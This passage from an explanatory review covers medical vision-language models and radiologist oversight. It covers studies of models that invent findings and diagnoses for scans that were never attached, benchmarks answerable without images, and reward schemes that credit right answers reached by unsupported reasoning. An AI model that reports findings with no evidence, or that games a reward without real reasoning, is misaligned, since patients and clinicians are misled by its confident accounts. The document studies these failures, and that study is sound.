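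Wu and colleagues then gave the models help with reading the images in SLAKE, one of the five question sets, which comes with boxes marking the relevant region of each image. They added the box's coordinates and a stronger model's description of the image to the prompt. With both aids, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with chain of thought and from 71.9% to 84.4% with direct answers. InternVL3 and Lingshu showed the same pattern, but Hulu-Med still did better with direct answers (88.5%, against 77.9% with chain of thought). Incorrect boxes and descriptions made chain-of-thought answers less accurate.

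This supports the idea that poor perception causes most of the loss. Wu and colleagues say that the aids reverse the ranking of the two methods, but in the three models where chain of thought led, it led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so it did little more than catch up. The descriptions may also have contained some of the answers, in which case the model no longer had to read the image.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

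The clearest evidence that a model can describe an image without seeing it comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to satellite photographs and birds. They sent the questions without the images, and without mentioning that anything was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response pointed out the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted responses that did neither as mirages.

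Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that the study covered 12 models and had not yet been peer reviewed. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time when there was no image. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Consumer chat products detected the missing image more often than developer versions did, but the difference disappeared when the prompt stated that it had one attachment.

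Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses models invent by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common single responses, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma, which all call for urgent action. The researchers wrote in the prompt that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the proportions probably don't apply to other wordings. Invented results can also be falsely reassuring. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a missing chest X-ray, it reported clear lungs and no acute abnormality.

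Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole input, not just a detail of it. A report on a missing scan still fits mode 3, since no image supports its statements. This could happen in a hospital when an upload fails and the software continues without the image.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't prevent hallucination. *CheXthought* (2026), which presents a collection of radiologists' reasoning about chest X-rays, tested models with a prompt that asked for an interpretation with step-by-step diagnostic reasoning but included no image. Every model produced abnormal findings every time.

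### What this means for benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. If a model can answer many of them without the image, a higher score with chain-of-thought prompting may only mean that the model got better at using the text.

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure overstates how much the models could answer without images, because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in the test had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would average 50%. A model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

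Gu and colleagues ran a stricter test, using 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and still scored 37.7% without them. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the score without images fell to 20%, so the original wrong options had evidently helped the model find the right one. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, as a clinic would want.

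In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the public training questions, with the images removed. On the hidden test questions, the model outscored all the leading models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The wording and answer patterns therefore reveal many of the answers, and a model can score well and explain its answers plausibly without reading the X-ray. The result doesn't show that the model can diagnose patients, because it had practised on questions from the same source and the radiologists had not.

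Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories with this instruction than when the image was simply left out, so the usual filter may miss many flawed questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image and without being told it was missing. This eliminated 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models in two. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of questions, so the procedure also removes many sound ones.

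Captions cause a similar problem. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) withholds the captions that accompany the images in PMC-VQA, another common benchmark, because they can correlate with the correct answers.

A fair test of reasoning about images must score both direct answers and chain of thought, each with and without the image. For example, a model might score 60% with the image and 50% without it when answering directly, and 66% and 58% when using chain of thought. A paper that reported only the scores with images would show a gain of 6 points. But the image adds 10 points to direct answers and only 8 to chain of thought, so the whole gain came from the text.

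### Tying the steps to the image

Developers have tried to make models reason from the image by changing how they train them. *CoMT* (2024), short for chain-of-medical-thought, was an early attempt. It rewrote radiology reports from two public collections as chains of questions and answers that imitate the stages of a diagnosis, and trained models on these chains. *CoMT* reports that these models did about 2–5% better on MediHall, the score that weights errors by severity, than models trained on the original reports. They did 5–8% better than models trained on reports rephrased by GPT-4, which the paper takes as proof that the chains helped and not just the extra variety of text. But the two margins imply that the rephrased reports were generally worse training material than the originals, so they were an easy comparison to beat. The study tested training, and its results do not carry over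 to a prompt.

Region-grounded reasoning links each step to a place in the image. For *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 12,000 medical images with boxes and matching reasoning steps. They report that training on these annotations improved the models' interpretability, robustness and ability to point to the correct region. In the example of the false effusion, the model would have to draw a box around the right costophrenic angle when it calls the angle blunted. A radiologist could then check the claim in seconds. But a model can place the box correctly and still misjudge what is inside it.

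Reinforcement learning needs fewer expert annotations because it rewards results. In *Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a model with 2 billion parameters produced several responses to each OmniMedVQA question. A response earned one point for the correct option and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training then made responses that scored above the group average more likely. If four responses have the right format and two also have the right answer, they score 2, 2, 1 and 1, and training favours the first two even if their reasoning is wrong.

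An example in the paper shows how this can happen. The model must choose whether an abdominal CT scan shows pneumonia, sinusitis, urinary stones or osteoporosis. It writes that the abnormality is not immediately clear, then mentions a large, dense mass that "could suggest" stones, and correctly picks urinary stones. It could have reached that answer by ruling out diseases of the chest and the face.

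Lai and colleagues also trained a version that received no points if it wrote anything except the answer. It averaged 72.5% accuracy, against 69.9% for the version that reasoned, which did better on ultrasound. They suspect that without good medical examples, the model reuses reasoning patterns from everyday images.

Developers can make the reward depend more on the content of the image. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that first learned from examples of radiologists' reasoning and then earned rewards for correctly listing the abnormalities in an X-ray. A whole list is harder to get right by eliminating options, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether each step describes something visible. In a reader study, the written reasoning helped radiologists finish reports sooner and, according to the paper, look for errors. It also made them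 more confident, which is an advantage only if the reasoning is right.

### Do the written steps determine the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. When a model reads a scan, the image must determine the reasoning steps, and the steps must determine the answer. Researchers can test these links by altering the image to see whether the steps change, and altering the steps to see whether the answer changes.

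Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the connection between steps and answer in two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on VQA-RAD. A language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and worked out which answer the edited text implied. Bhowal and colleagues then put the edited text in the place of the model's own reasoning and had it write only the answer. They calculated

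share that follows the edit = answers that match the edited reasoning / cases in which the edit should change the answer

Changing the content of the reasoning altered the answer in 73.5% of 479 cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% of 406 for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so the new content caused most of the changes. When the prompt presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the shares fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. Published faithfulness scores therefore depend on how researchers insert the change.

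The result also depended on which detail was edited. LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74.3%. When the edit changed the side of the body, LLaVA-Med followed 5 of 29 (17%) and MedGemma followed 18 of 38 (47%). These samples are small, but LLaVA-Med did far worse on side than on any other detail, and MedGemma did much worse on side than on presence. A mistake about the side could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body.

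The experiment has other weaknesses. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, too short for much step-by-step reasoning, and the model answered only 57.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly, not much better than chance. No clinician checked the edits. But the results suggest that a false first observation is harmful, because a model that writes that an effusion is present will usually answer as if it is, even when the image shows none.

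Bhowal and colleagues conclude that someone who reads such a chain is reading what produced the answer. This conclusion covers only the link between the steps and the answer. The steps seem less closely tied to the image, since models write equally convincing steps without one. One of the study's own results also suggests this. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one and presented the edited text as evidence, the edits changed 68.3% of MedGemma's answers, up from 55.9% with the real image.

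To test how much the image influences the answer, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different option, which changed the correct answer but left the text the same. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so the whole drop can't be attributed to a failure to use the image.

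*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a more precise way to check whether an explanation points to the part of the image that drives the model's answer. The researchers take chest X-rays on which experts have boxed a finding and ask the model whether the finding is present. They then use software to edit the boxed region and keep only the cases in which this shows that the region drives the answer, which gives them a known region to compare the explanation with. According to the paper, chest X-rays are the only type of medical image for which both the expert boxes and suitable editing software are publicly available.

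### Which errors written steps can correct

Written steps are most likely to help with mode 4, where the findings are right but the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. The task then resembles the text questions on which Kim and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped. The results with boxes and descriptions suggest that the gain may be small even then, but a reader can at least see where the inference went wrong.

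Most of the evidence suggests that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't help with mode 3, statements that the image doesn't support. It lowered accuracy in nearly every comparison by Wu and colleagues, and it didn't stop models from describing missing scans. Better image reading, or an outside cue that directs the model to the right region, seems more likely to help.

Mode 5 covers several kinds of invented detail, and prompting won't affect them all equally. A model that writes "left" in one step may not refer to the left in its answer, and it can state a lesion's size without measuring it. References to earlier scans are easier to control because records show whether an earlier scan exists. Before the model makes a comparison, a prompt could have it list the examinations it received. Because models often fail to notice a missing image, ordinary software should check this list against the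 files sent.

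## What does radiologist review of AI flags remove, and at what cost?

Most measurements of human review in medical imaging AI come from studies of detectors, which mark suspected disease in a finished image, so they concern failure mode 2. These measurements don't show how well radiologists catch an invented sentence in a draft report.

### Before, alongside or after the radiologist

The effect of a false flag depends on when the software reads the scan. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes triage systems that read scans before the radiologist and move suspected emergencies up the queue. In one clinical deployment, triage shortened the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a blood clot in the lungs. But a false flag also moves a scan up the queue before any radiologist has seen it, so other patients wait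 longer. The radiologist can still keep the false finding out of the report.

Software that works alongside the radiologist displays its marks during the reading. This is the arrangement in which the radiologist can reject a false mark before it reaches the report and affects care.

Software can also run after the radiologist signs the report, comparing it with the image and flagging possible findings that the report lacks. By then, the doctor who ordered the scan may have acted on the report. A flag has no effect unless a reviewer upholds it and the hospital amends the report.

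### The Dutch double-reading study

The most quoted figures on radiologist review come from software that read radiographs after the radiologist had. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial system on old radiographs from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. The system looked for abnormalities in each image and used fixed rules to extract the findings from the radiologist's report. It flagged a radiograph if it found something in the image that might need action, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung, and the report did not seem to mention it.

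A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed every flag and selected those that pointed to a clinically relevant miss, meaning an overlooked finding that could change the patient's treatment and cause harm if left unreported. A radiologist at each hospital then reviewed the selected cases.

| Stage | Radiographs | Per 1,000 radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed by the software | 25,104 | 1,000 |
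| Flagged | 5,289 | 211 |
| Selected by the vendor's radiologist | 47 | 1.9 |
| Confirmed by the hospitals | 35 | 1.4 |

The 35 confirmed misses were 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air between the lung and the chest wall) and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with something other than air). Thirteen of the nodules measured at least 1 cm. In one patient with ovarian cancer, the report called the radiograph normal, but a CT scan confirmed that the flagged spot was a metastasis.

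The hospitals rejected the other 12 cases. In seven, they did not think the finding was clearly present. In three, the finding was already known and had not changed since an earlier scan. The vendor's radiologist could not know this because the review platform did not include earlier scans. The hospitals judged the remaining two clinically irrelevant.

The vendor's radiologist reviewed all 5,289 flags in less than five hours, or about 3 seconds per flag. That is about 10 minutes per 1,000 radiographs, or seven to eight minutes per confirmed miss. These figures exclude the hospital radiologists' time and the work of amending reports and recalling patients.

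A reviewer can dismiss an obvious false alarm in three seconds, but might need longer to judge a faint nodule. Topff and colleagues did not have anyone recheck the rejected flags, so they don't know how many real misses the reviewer dismissed. If the reviewer was wrong about 1% of the 5,242 rejections, about 52 relevant findings were missed again, more than the 35 that the review recovered. The hospitals disagreed with a quarter of the reviewer's selections, so the judgement was not easy. Nobody reviewed the 19,815 radiographs without flags either, so the number of misses the software overlooked is unknown.

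### What the 99.1% figure counts

Alshahrani and Behzad cite this study as showing that "99.1% of AI flags required human correction". That wording is misleading, because 99.1% is the share of flags that the vendor's radiologist did not select (5,242 of 5,289). Adding the flags that the hospitals rejected would raise it to 99.3%.

In this retrospective study, the flags were queries about reports that radiologists had already signed, some for radiographs that were years old. When the reviewer rejected a flag, no false finding was about to reach a patient, and the patient's record did not have to change. Alshahrani and Behzad write in their review's abstract that experts had to correct the flags "before clinical use", which fits software that works alongside the radiologist but not this study.

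Many of the rejected flags were not false. The software raised a flag if the report did not name a finding explicitly, even when the radiologist had obviously seen it. In a random tenth of the flagged cases, Topff and colleagues found that 94 of 529 reports (17.8%) used general phrases such as "known extensive disease" or "congestion". In such cases, the software may have correctly detected a finding that the radiologist had good reason not to name. The reviewer did not record a reason for each rejection, so the 5,242 rejected flags cannot be divided into false findings and real but irrelevant ones.

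The count also leaves out nodules that the software correctly detected and the report already mentioned, because these raised no flag. Better radiologists would make the same software look worse, because it would have fewer real misses to find. If the radiologists had missed nothing, the reviewer would have rejected every flag.

The figure is also a poor measure of hallucination, because the system was a detector and generated neither images nor prose.

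### Why so few flags lead to a real finding

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. If a correct flag is one where the hospital confirmed a clinically relevant miss, the PPV in the Dutch study was 35 of 5,289, or 0.7%. PPV also depends on how rare the target is, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the software is especially poor.

*Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, published in 2020, tested a nodule detector on radiographs from a trial of lung cancer screening. The detector had a sensitivity of 94% for malignant nodules, meaning that it caught 94% of them, and a specificity of 83%, meaning that it raised no alarm for 83% of people without one. In a group of 5,485 heavy smokers with 34 malignant nodules, that works out at about 32 correct flags. The other 17% of the healthy group produces about 927 false ones, so the PPV is

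32 / (32 + 927) ≈ 3%

The detector flags 17% of people without cancer, which is its false-positive rate, and 97% of its flags are false. The term "false positives" could refer to either figure, so a claim that uses it is unclear without a definition.

When software checks signed reports, the findings it is meant to catch are even rarer, because the first radiologist has already found most of the disease. The system in the Dutch study raised about one unnecessary flag for every five radiographs. For half of its flags to be relevant, it could have raised only 35 unnecessary flags in total, or about one for every 700 radiographs.

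Topff and colleagues compare their results with those of two other systems for detecting missed findings. Hwang and colleagues ran software on chest radiographs that radiologists had reported as normal. Cavallo and colleagues searched emergency CT scans for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm.

| Scans checked | Flags per 1,000 scans | Relevant misses per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,104 chest radiographs, Dutch hospitals | 211 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
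| 4,208 chest radiographs reported as normal (Hwang) | 165 | 24.5 | 15% |
| 19,246 emergency CT scans (Cavallo) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 68% |

The CT system found slightly more relevant misses per 1,000 scans than the Dutch one, with about one-eightieth of the flags. Its task was easier because it was limited to one type of finding above a minimum size, and nodules show up much better on CT. The high yield in Hwang's study probably reflects a broader definition of a relevant miss. Even so, the comparison suggests that a hospital can considerably reduce the work of review by narrowing what the software looks for.

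### Marks that appear during the reading

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared the output of an FDA-cleared nodule detector with the final reports for 650 consecutive chest CT examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital. The 18 radiologists who wrote the reports could see the software's output while they worked.

The software and the report agreed completely in 104 examinations (16.0%) and differed in the other 546 (84.0%). In 340 examinations, they differed on an actionable nodule, meaning one that could affect how doctors classify or manage the patient. The software had missed or wrongly detected such a nodule in 180 of these, measured it differently in 70, put it in the wrong lobe in 50 and misjudged its density type in 40. The other 206 differed only in details or less important nodules. An experienced thoracic radiologist reviewed the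 discrepant cases and agreed with the original report in all but two.

In 544 examinations, the radiologist saw AI output that the adjudicator considered wrong and did not copy it into the report. This is better evidence that radiologists correct AI errors before they affect care than anything in the Dutch study.

The 84.0% combines invented nodules, missed nodules and wrong measurements, so it is not a false-positive rate. A single disagreement also made a whole examination count as discrepant. The boundary between serious and minor differences is doubtful too. Actionable nodules are generally defined as 6 mm or larger, yet the published examples of missed actionable nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm.

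The adjudicator, one of the study's three authors, could see both the software's output and the original report, which may have made it easier to agree with the report. No one adjudicated the 104 examinations in which the software and the report agreed, so if a radiologist had accepted a false nodule from the software, the case would have counted as agreement. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could make the software look better than it is. It could also hide cases in which radiologists failed to catch the software's errors.

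Breast cancer screening provides prospective evidence from software used on new patients. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram first. If neither recalled the woman but the software flagged her scan, an arbitrator decided whether to recall her. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with a minimal increase in recalls. Of these cancers, 83.3% were invasive and 47.0% measured 10 mm or less. The design resembles Dutch double reading, but it added a human decision to a working screening programme and counted cancers instead of missed findings. Its success depended on the arbitrator as well as the software, because every flag would otherwise have led to a recall.

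### Do radiologists cut the false positives?

Alshahrani and Behzad give two answers. In one place, they write that radiologist override reduces AI false-positive rates by an average of about 83.7%. In another, the reduction is about 18%. A chart in the same review shows false-positive rates of 5.8–27.6% for unreviewed AI and 2.4–12.6% after override. The midpoints of those ranges are 16.7% and 7.5%, which gives a third answer:

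(16.7 − 7.5) / 16.7 = 55%

Comparing the lower ends gives a 59% reduction, and comparing the upper ends gives 54%. An average over individual studies could differ from all of these figures, but the review does not list the reductions it averaged.

Of the three sources the chart cites, only a 2022 reader study by Ahn and colleagues is a plausible source of the ranges. The MRI motion-correction study by Safari and colleagues involved no radiologists overriding AI, and the chart probably cites it only for the PSNR figures in its other half. In Topff's study, the software flagged 21.1% of the radiographs and the vendor's radiologist selected 0.2%, both far outside the range of 2.4–12.6%.

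Ahn and colleagues had radiologists look for pneumonia, nodules, pneumothorax and pleural effusion on chest radiographs, with and without AI. Readers found more disease with AI. For example, sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 96.5% for pneumothorax and from 56.7% to 62.9% for nodules. According to Alshahrani and Behzad's summary, specificity did not change significantly for any of the four conditions. So readers raised about as many false alarms with AI as without it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Suggests AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation* reports that the study left out readings longer than three minutes, which made up less than 10% of the data but may have included many of the hardest cases.

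*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* quotes Ahn's specificity for nodules as 0.731 for the software alone. That means a false alarm on 26.9% of radiographs without a nodule, close to the review's 27.6%. The review's ranges may therefore compare the software alone with radiologists who had its help. If so, the gap shows that radiologists are more cautious than the software, which they also were without its help. It doesn't show how many of the software's false flags they rejected.

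The origin of the 18% is uncertain too. The best candidate is a randomised trial by Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023), *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, which Alshahrani and Behzad list in their references. The trial assigned 10,476 people at a health screening centre to have their radiograph read with or without AI. Among those whom the radiologist reported as positive, the share of false referrals was 45.9% with AI and 56.0% without, a relative difference of 18%. The 18% could also be a rounding of the 17.8% of flagged Dutch reports that had general wording, but neither figure measures radiologists overriding AI.

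The trial's raw counts are more informative than the percentages.

| Outcome | With AI (5,238 people) | Without AI (5,238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reports | 122 | 100 |
| False referrals | 56 | 56 |
| Actionable nodules found | 31 | 13 |
| Malignant nodules found | 8 | 0 |

In Nam and colleagues' trial, radiologists sent the same number of people for unnecessary follow-up with and without AI, but with AI they found more than twice as many actionable nodules. The false-referral rate was lower with AI only because the radiologists made more correct referrals, and the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.14). The trial is still the strongest evidence of its kind for chest radiographs. It was the only randomised trial among the 34 studies of AI and lung nodules on chest radiographs included in *A Systematic Review* (Megat Ramli, Aizuddin and colleagues, 2025). It took place at a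 single centre with three experienced radiologists, so the results may not apply to less experienced readers.

Other studies that seem to show radiologist review reducing false positives also measure the effect of AI on radiologists, not the reverse. HealthExec's *AI improves radiologist accuracy, reduces false-positive findings* reports that readers' false positives fell from 0.20 to 0.18 per radiograph with AI assistance. The study appears to be by Sim and colleagues. Alshahrani and Behzad also cite their work, but under the title of a COVID-19 paper and with an article number that Topff's reference list assigns to a different nodule study. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) describes an experiment in which attending radiologists recommended fewer chest CT scans with AI (11.7%, down from 16.4%).

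AI can also make radiologists raise more false alarms. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of nodule detection on CT, found higher sensitivity with AI. Five of its studies also reported false positives per scan, and the number rose in four. Too few reported the spread of their results for the researchers to estimate the average increase.

To measure what review removes, researchers would need to record every flag the software shows, which ones the radiologist accepts, and what a later CT scan or biopsy finds. If the software raised 100 false flags and radiologists accepted 20, review would have removed 80% of them. None of the sources behind the 83.7% or the 18% appears to have measured this. Radiologists could probably remove a large share of false flags. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three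 AI tools with radiologists who read the same screening radiographs independently. The tools produced 65 to 147 false positives per 1,000 examinations, while the radiologists produced two. But the tools also found more of the suspected cancers, so a reviewer as reluctant to flag findings as those radiologists might reject some of the extra true findings along with the false ones.

### The work that flags create, and the cases without flags

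How much time review adds depends on the workflow. In the CT meta-analysis, reading took longer when radiologists read the scan alone before seeing the software's marks, but the increase was not statistically significant. When the marks were visible from the start, reading time did not differ significantly either. Reading alone first gives radiologists an independent opinion to compare with the software's, so a hospital that shows the marks from the start to save time gives up some of that independence.

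AI can also reduce radiologists' work by replacing a reader. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms in which AI acted as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, and a second radiologist read only the rest. This removed up to 87% of the second human readings while maintaining screening performance. However, no second radiologist reads the cases in which the AI and the first radiologist agree, so nobody would catch an error they both make.

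Each upheld flag requires follow-up, which doesn't always happen. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* followed patients in non-respiratory clinics after software flagged a possible nodule on their chest radiographs. Only 31.7% had a CT scan. Of the 512 who did, 71.5% had a real nodule and 36 (7%) had lung cancer. These percentages don't measure the software's PPV, because doctors probably ordered CT scans for the patients they were most worried about. The other two-thirds had no CT scan to show whether the flag was false or a cancer had been missed.

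Reviewing flags also doesn't catch disease that the software fails to flag. RSNA describes a comparison of four commercial tools on 2,040 chest radiographs from Danish hospitals. The tools detected between 72% and 91% of cases of airspace disease, such as pneumonia, and missed the rest. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software analysed 990 CT scans, missed relevant lesions in 23 cases and graded another six as less serious than the reference reading did. None of these 29 cases was a cancer treated during the study, and all would count as negative under newer criteria from 2025.

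## How often do radiologists miss the AI's errors?

When a radiologist accepts a wrong AI result, the error is hard to find afterwards because there is no disagreement to count. Researchers therefore take cases with a known answer, show readers a wrong AI result for some of them, and count how often the readers follow it. These experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. The opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, is to dismiss AI output even when it is right.

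### What planted errors do to readers

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* details the best-known experiment, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a breast finding is. They believed a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The researchers made the first 10 correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

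*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how false alarms affect readers of brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variant, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. The table gives the results of both experiments by reader experience. The last two columns cover only the scans with a false mark.

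| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The mammography figures compare readings made with wrong AI suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice, so it overstates how much worse they did than they would have without AI.

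The aneurysm study does have an unaided comparison, and it shows that automation bias also occurs in newer work, at least among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers were unaffected, but 30 readings per group probably means three people reading ten scans each, which is weak evidence that experts are immune. Experts in the mammography study were clearly affected. The task may partly explain the difference. A reader who doubts an aneurysm mark can follow the artery from slice to slice to see what the mark is, whereas a BI-RADS grade is a judgement that can't be checked this way.

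Experience also seems to protect less against missed disease. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that readers at every level of experience were equally susceptible when the mammography suggestions wrongly downgraded a finding.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted radiographs and then saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heat map of the suspicious area. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the average change in points is

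13.4p − 4.8(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p exceeds about 26%. For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points from right answers and lost 9.6 from wrong ones, the threshold is about 42%. By this measure even a mediocre AI helps. But the calculation treats all errors as equal, and the students became less accurate by 3.4 points on the examinations that showed disease, where a mistake can mean a missed diagnosis.

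*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also cites a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 points from their own baseline. Roughly 5 to 11 points is probably a better estimate of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, compared with no advice, than the 60 points from mammography. These losses are still averages over particular sets of cases, and none of the figures measures how often radiologists miss AI errors in hospitals.

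Wrong AI advice can also change a radiologist's decision without changing how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave breast imaging residents wrong estimates of cancer risk. The estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS grades, but did make their recommendations for the patient less accurate. Residents changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly. A check that only compared the described finding with the image would have passed these cases.

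Telling clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest radiographs in which clinicians followed such advice even after researchers had warned them. According to the review, nobody has run a comparable experiment with sonographers during live scanning, so the size of the effect in ultrasound is unknown.

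### Rejecting correct results

Routine data are better suited to measuring the opposite mistake. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, compared radiologists' reports with the output of Aidoc's software for 32,501 CT scans of the lung arteries. The radiologists knew the AI's result when they looked for clots. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they agreed with it in 97.8% of cases, which leaves about 715 disagreements.

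AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covered an earlier presentation of the work, reports that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements. If that share held in the published version, radiologists corrected about 550 errors by overruling the software and introduced about 165, or one in every 200 scans. The comparison can't measure how often the radiologist and the software were both wrong.

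A mammography study found that radiologists can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed an initial reading by either AI or a person. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI error as after a human error. For example, if second readers corrected half of the human errors, they would correct about two-thirds of the AI's. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

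Despite this scepticism, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have kept the readers more alert than they would be after hundreds of normal scans.

Frequent false alarms seem likely to encourage aversion to the AI. A radiologist who has dismissed a hundred useless flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too, and may dismiss a real finding. In a survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents cited by *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, 37% named a lack of trust as an obstacle to using AI. The review adds that someone who distrusts the software at first may come to rely on it too much as it becomes familiar.

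### Better software, weaker checking

The number of errors that get past review depends on two rates:

errors that survive per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × e × m

where e is the share of AI results that are wrong and m is the share of those wrong results that the radiologist accepts. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and radiologists accept 20% of its errors. Then 20 errors survive per 1,000 cases. If a better version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but radiologists trust it more and accept 60% of its errors, 12 survive. Patients are better off, although review now catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%.

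These numbers are hypothetical, but the two rates seem to be connected. In a study by Lee and colleagues, summarised in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest radiographs, half of them with malignant nodules. More accurate AI improved the readers' performance and made them more likely to accept its suggestions. A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists will catch the same share of errors after a software update.

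AI can improve readers' overall accuracy when its errors are the ones it makes naturally. In a prostate MRI study cited by the same review, 61 readers assessed 360 examinations. With AI, they found more cancers (sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8%) and raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%). Studies that plant errors need many wrong results to measure how readers respond to them, so the mammography experiment, in which 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, does not predict the net effect of a product that errs less often.

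Time pressure should make automation bias worse, since accepting a result takes less time than checking it. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, cite research that links the bias to tasks that are complex to check. The studies above compared kinds of advice and levels of experience but didn't vary time pressure, so we can't use them to estimate how many more errors a radiologist would accept at the end of a busy shift.

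### Reading before seeing the AI

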